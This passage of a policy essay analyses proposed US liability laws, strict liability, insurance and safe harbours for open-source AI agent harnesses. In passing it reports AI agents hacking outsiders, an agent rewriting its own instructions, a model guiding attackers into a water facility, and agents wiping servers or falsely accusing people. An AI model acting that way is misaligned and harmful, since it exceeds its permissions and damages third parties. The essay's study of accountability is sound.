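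The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. It would also forbid developers from including such terms, so it might prohibit the disclaimer that the MIT licence requires every copy to keep.

The Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American representative to receive lawsuits before offering a system in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary. This would be a small expense for Moonshot, but a student in Vienna who puts an agent on GitHub might not know the rule exists.

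Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) raises two other objections. The bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law, which may be unfair to developers who couldn't have known the rules. It is also hard to identify a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that changes as it learns. An agent that has rewritten its own instructions after installation would be a difficult case.

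### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after several AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outsiders. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires proof of intent. Prosecutors may not find that proof when an agent acts by itself.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's plan would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Accounts of the exact standard for operators differ. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. 葉 (2026) writes in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the operator must know that the agent will cause damage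 recklessly. The first version could cover someone who knew only that the agent was running, while the second would exclude most people whose agents behave unexpectedly.

Developers would be liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, what their agents could do. According to 葉, they would face both criminal and civil liability, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. That threat may be suitable for a company with a security department, but it would be severe for volunteers, because "should have known" is close to ordinary carelessness. Many would stop publishing rather than risk a criminal charge.

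In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim not to have known it was possible. The argument is weaker for a harness publisher, because its agent might be unable to hack anything with one model and very good at it with the next. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, doubts that changing the hacking law would help, since such laws are meant to apply regardless of the technology used.

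### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. As Stanciuc describes it, a developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

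This would close the gap that worries Gabriel Weil. If a careful operator's agent wiped a stranger's server, the developer would pay. A closed product may have only one developer, but for OpenClaw the term could cover the foundation, the model provider, a fork's maintainer or all three. A definition limited to companies that train models would exempt the volunteers, while one that includes anyone who builds an agent would make them liable for accidents they could not prevent.

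Hawley's proposals put him at odds with much of his party. Roll Call reports that other Republicans on his subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China, and the White House prefers lawsuits under existing law. A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum takes almost the opposite approach to the four proposals. It would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. This would protect the volunteers from claims over a fraudster's fork, but it would also protect OpenAI.

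### Five years of liability for open weights

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which costs on the order of $100 million. The catastrophes covered are 100 deaths, substantial injury to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

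The losses in the invented case are far too small to meet the bill's threshold. But the bill adds up property damage over 12 months, so a model that wiped $20,000 of data on each of 50,001 computers would qualify. Infrastructure cases could also qualify without any deaths. According to 葉, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told a Senate hearing in September about an AI model that guided attackers into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials.

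Under this bill, a developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or derivative within five years. If a hobbyist trained away a model's refusals and a criminal then used it to shut down a power grid, the original developer would probably have to pay, because people who hold weights are known to remove refusals. The hobbyist would owe nothing under the bill. The publisher of the harness would also owe nothing, because the bill exempts companies and people who build a model into an agent, suppliers of tools and software libraries, and deployers. They could still be sued for negligence.

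This division of responsibility makes sense, because only the developer can decide whether to release the weights, and a harness adds little to the danger. But the bill's open-weight rule applies to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill does not define. A state court would also have trouble collecting from Moonshot or another developer in China, where the leading open-weight models come from.

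The five-year limit may be too long or too short, depending on the threat. A model released in 2026 will be old by 2031, and an attacker would probably use a newer one. But knowledge of how to make a weapon would still be dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) also offers a companion bill that extends ordinary product liability to smaller harms. It treats the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer unless someone alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Distributors and deployers could share liability according to their contribution, so the company that sold the fork might be liable under this bill even though the ARCH Act exempts it.

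### Why SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't reach a harness project

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to companies that train very large models. The main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The volunteers have trained no model and have no revenue, so neither law covers them. The OpenClaw Foundation is also outside both laws, because neither bases coverage on the number of users. The position of a fork maintainer who retrains a huge open-weight model is less clear, since California's law counts computing used for later changes to a model. But a hobbyist would still be far below the revenue threshold.

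These laws also give injured people no new right to damages, although the state can fine a company that breaks the rules. A published safety plan could still help an injured person in an ordinary lawsuit if it showed that the company had ignored its own precautions.

Congress has considered a similar approach. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released on 4 June. The draft would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A harness project would again have no such duties unless it also trained frontier models.

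This is a reasonable limit for rules about catastrophic risk, but it leaves nobody with a duty to keep a popular harness safe.

### The economic argument for strict liability

Under negligence law, a publisher that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that this gives people too little reason to consider whether to do something dangerous at all. Strict liability makes them pay for every accident, so they must weigh the full harm against the benefit. It also gives them a reason to take precautions that a court would never have thought to require.

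Strict liability also makes a victim's case easier. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is locked inside a few laboratories. It compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also supports strict liability. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would apply it to developers and deployers for serious injuries and deaths connected to AI hacking.

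In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that existing law does too little to deter criminal misuse. If a criminal's decision to misuse an AI system frees its developer from liability, the developer has less reason to make misuse difficult.

The argument is strong for a company that sells access to a closed model. It controls the product, sees how people use it and can raise its prices to cover the losses. Secrecy also makes such a company harder to sue. But anyone can inspect an open harness, so the customer's lawyer could find the missing approval step by comparing the fork with the original.

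### Publishers with no assets and no sales

Strict liability can't make people pay money they don't have. Suppose a publisher owns $20,000, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year. But the publisher can lose only $20,000, so its own expected loss is

1/100 × $20,000 = $200.

A publisher that cared only about money wouldn't spend $300 on a precaution, even one that prevented all the harm. It could reduce its exposure further by setting up a company with no assets.

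Volunteers who earn no revenue from an agent face a different problem. In the earlier example, 40,000 copies cause expected losses of $80,000 a year. If each operator gains $10 a year from the agent, the benefits total $400,000, so the agent is worth having. A seller could cover the losses by charging an extra $2 a year for each copy. The volunteers receive none of the $400,000, so under strict liability they would face an $80,000 bill with no income to cover it. It would be sensible for them to stop offering the agent, even though everybody else would be worse off without it.

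The volunteers also can't control forks. In the same example, a sandbox would prevent the losses, but only in copies that keep it. If half the operators removed it, the volunteers would still owe $40,000 a year for accidents in those copies. A rule that excused them from liability for harm caused by modifications would help, but the AI LEAD Act's version may not protect anyone who uses the MIT licence.

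If the volunteers stopped publishing, the existing copies would keep running. At the rate OpenClaw received security advisories in the spring, a month without maintainers would leave about 170 known flaws without an upstream fix. Other volunteers might keep publishing under pseudonyms, which would make them harder to sue or to warn about a flaw. No good evidence exists on how many volunteers would stop publishing, because no country has tried strict liability for free agent code.

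These difficulties mostly don't apply to companies that release large models. They may give the weights away, but a company that can spend $100 million on training usually has assets and other revenue and can choose what to release. It can't recall the weights either, which is a reason to make it consider the harm before release.

### Charging sellers and operators instead

One reply is to make whoever sells an agent strictly liable. The seller chooses which code to use, can restore a missing safeguard and can spread the cost across its customers. In the invented case, the company would pay about $2 a year for each customer if her risk were the same as in the example above. The EU's exclusion for non-commercial software works similarly. Sellers would also have a reason to pay for upstream security work, because the original project's bugs would cost them money.

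Another approach is to base liability on practical control. The proposed "Stop Rogue AI Act" would do this, according to Forkast, and would make it hard for developers to shift responsibility to users when the system's own design contributed to the harm. This would suit agents that have been forked several times, because a person who removed a sandbox would be liable for removing it. It would also lead to more disputes in court, because several people may control different parts of the same agent.

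Seller liability doesn't cover a free fork that somebody runs at home. The law could make the operator strictly liable to outsiders, much as California makes dog owners pay for bites even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. The operator benefits from the agent and decides what it can access, so this seems fair to the person the agent falsely accused. This rule wouldn't compensate an operator whose own photographs disappeared. Many operators also couldn't pay a large award, and an anonymous one might never be found.

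### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could help with the first of those problems, but many insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add new exclusions for generative AI to standard American business liability policies, so two businesses running the same agent may have different protection. Verisk, a company that drafts wording used across the industry, wrote the exclusions. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further and drafted an exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, meant for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes.

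Others sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Its chief executive said they could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. A single mistake wouldn't be enough, so an agent that consistently failed 1% of its tasks might never trigger such a policy, even if one failure wiped a disk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tests companies' agents against its own security standard and offers insurance to those that meet it.

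These products are for businesses. An American home insurance policy usually covers accidental injury to other people and damage to their property, but defamation cover is often an optional extra. The customer might therefore not be covered against the accused person's claim, and would be unlikely to recover the money her assistant sent to the wrong account.

A law could require insurance for AI agents, as most American states do for drivers. Regulators could fairly easily check that companies selling agents are insured, but they couldn't check every home computer. A bank might still demand proof of insurance before letting an agent make payments. The agent registries that Hadfield and colleagues propose could record the insurance.

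Insurers would struggle to set prices, because nobody knows how many agents are running or how often they cause losses. Past claims are a poor guide because a forked version may behave differently. Many copies can also fail at once. If one flaw caused $20,000 of damage in each of a quarter of the 40,000 copies, the claims would total $200 million. That is 2,500 times the expected annual loss from separate accidents, and it would bankrupt an insurer that had collected $2 a copy.

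American nuclear plants must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the plants contribute to a shared fund. AI companies could do the same for catastrophes, which the Future of Life Institute thinks no ordinary insurer could cover. Volunteers couldn't afford to contribute to such a fund, so compulsory insurance makes more sense for sellers and model developers.

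### Safe harbours for good security

A safe harbour is a rule that protects someone from liability if they follow specified practices. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognised security programme a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches. The American internet policy agency NTIA has asked whether AI developers who research risks or disclose incidents should get similar protection. The AI LEAD Act would give developers less protection, because a court could consider whether they had complied with safety rules but still find the product defective.

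Volunteers would have to be able to meet the conditions with little time or money. The conditions might include a contact for vulnerability reports, signed releases, a clear warning about removing the approval step and prompt notice of serious flaws. Requiring an outside audit would exclude most small projects. Requiring a sandbox by default would exclude OpenClaw in its current form, though the requirement might persuade the foundation to change the setting.

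The safe harbour should apply only to versions that meet its conditions, so that a company couldn't copy the code, remove the safeguards and still be protected. An unpaid maintainer who can't fix every flaw should be able to keep the protection by stating publicly that support has ended. Otherwise the rule would punish people for publishing code they no longer have time to maintain.

A list of practices can become outdated quickly, and some publishers would do only what it required. Victims would also lose a possible source of compensation. That loss is easier to defend if a seller or insured operator remains liable. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner for a Federal Trade Commission registry of agent sellers with certified privacy and security protections. The registry would not give sellers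 immunity from lawsuits, but an insurer could give certified sellers a discount without waiting for Congress to create a safe harbour.
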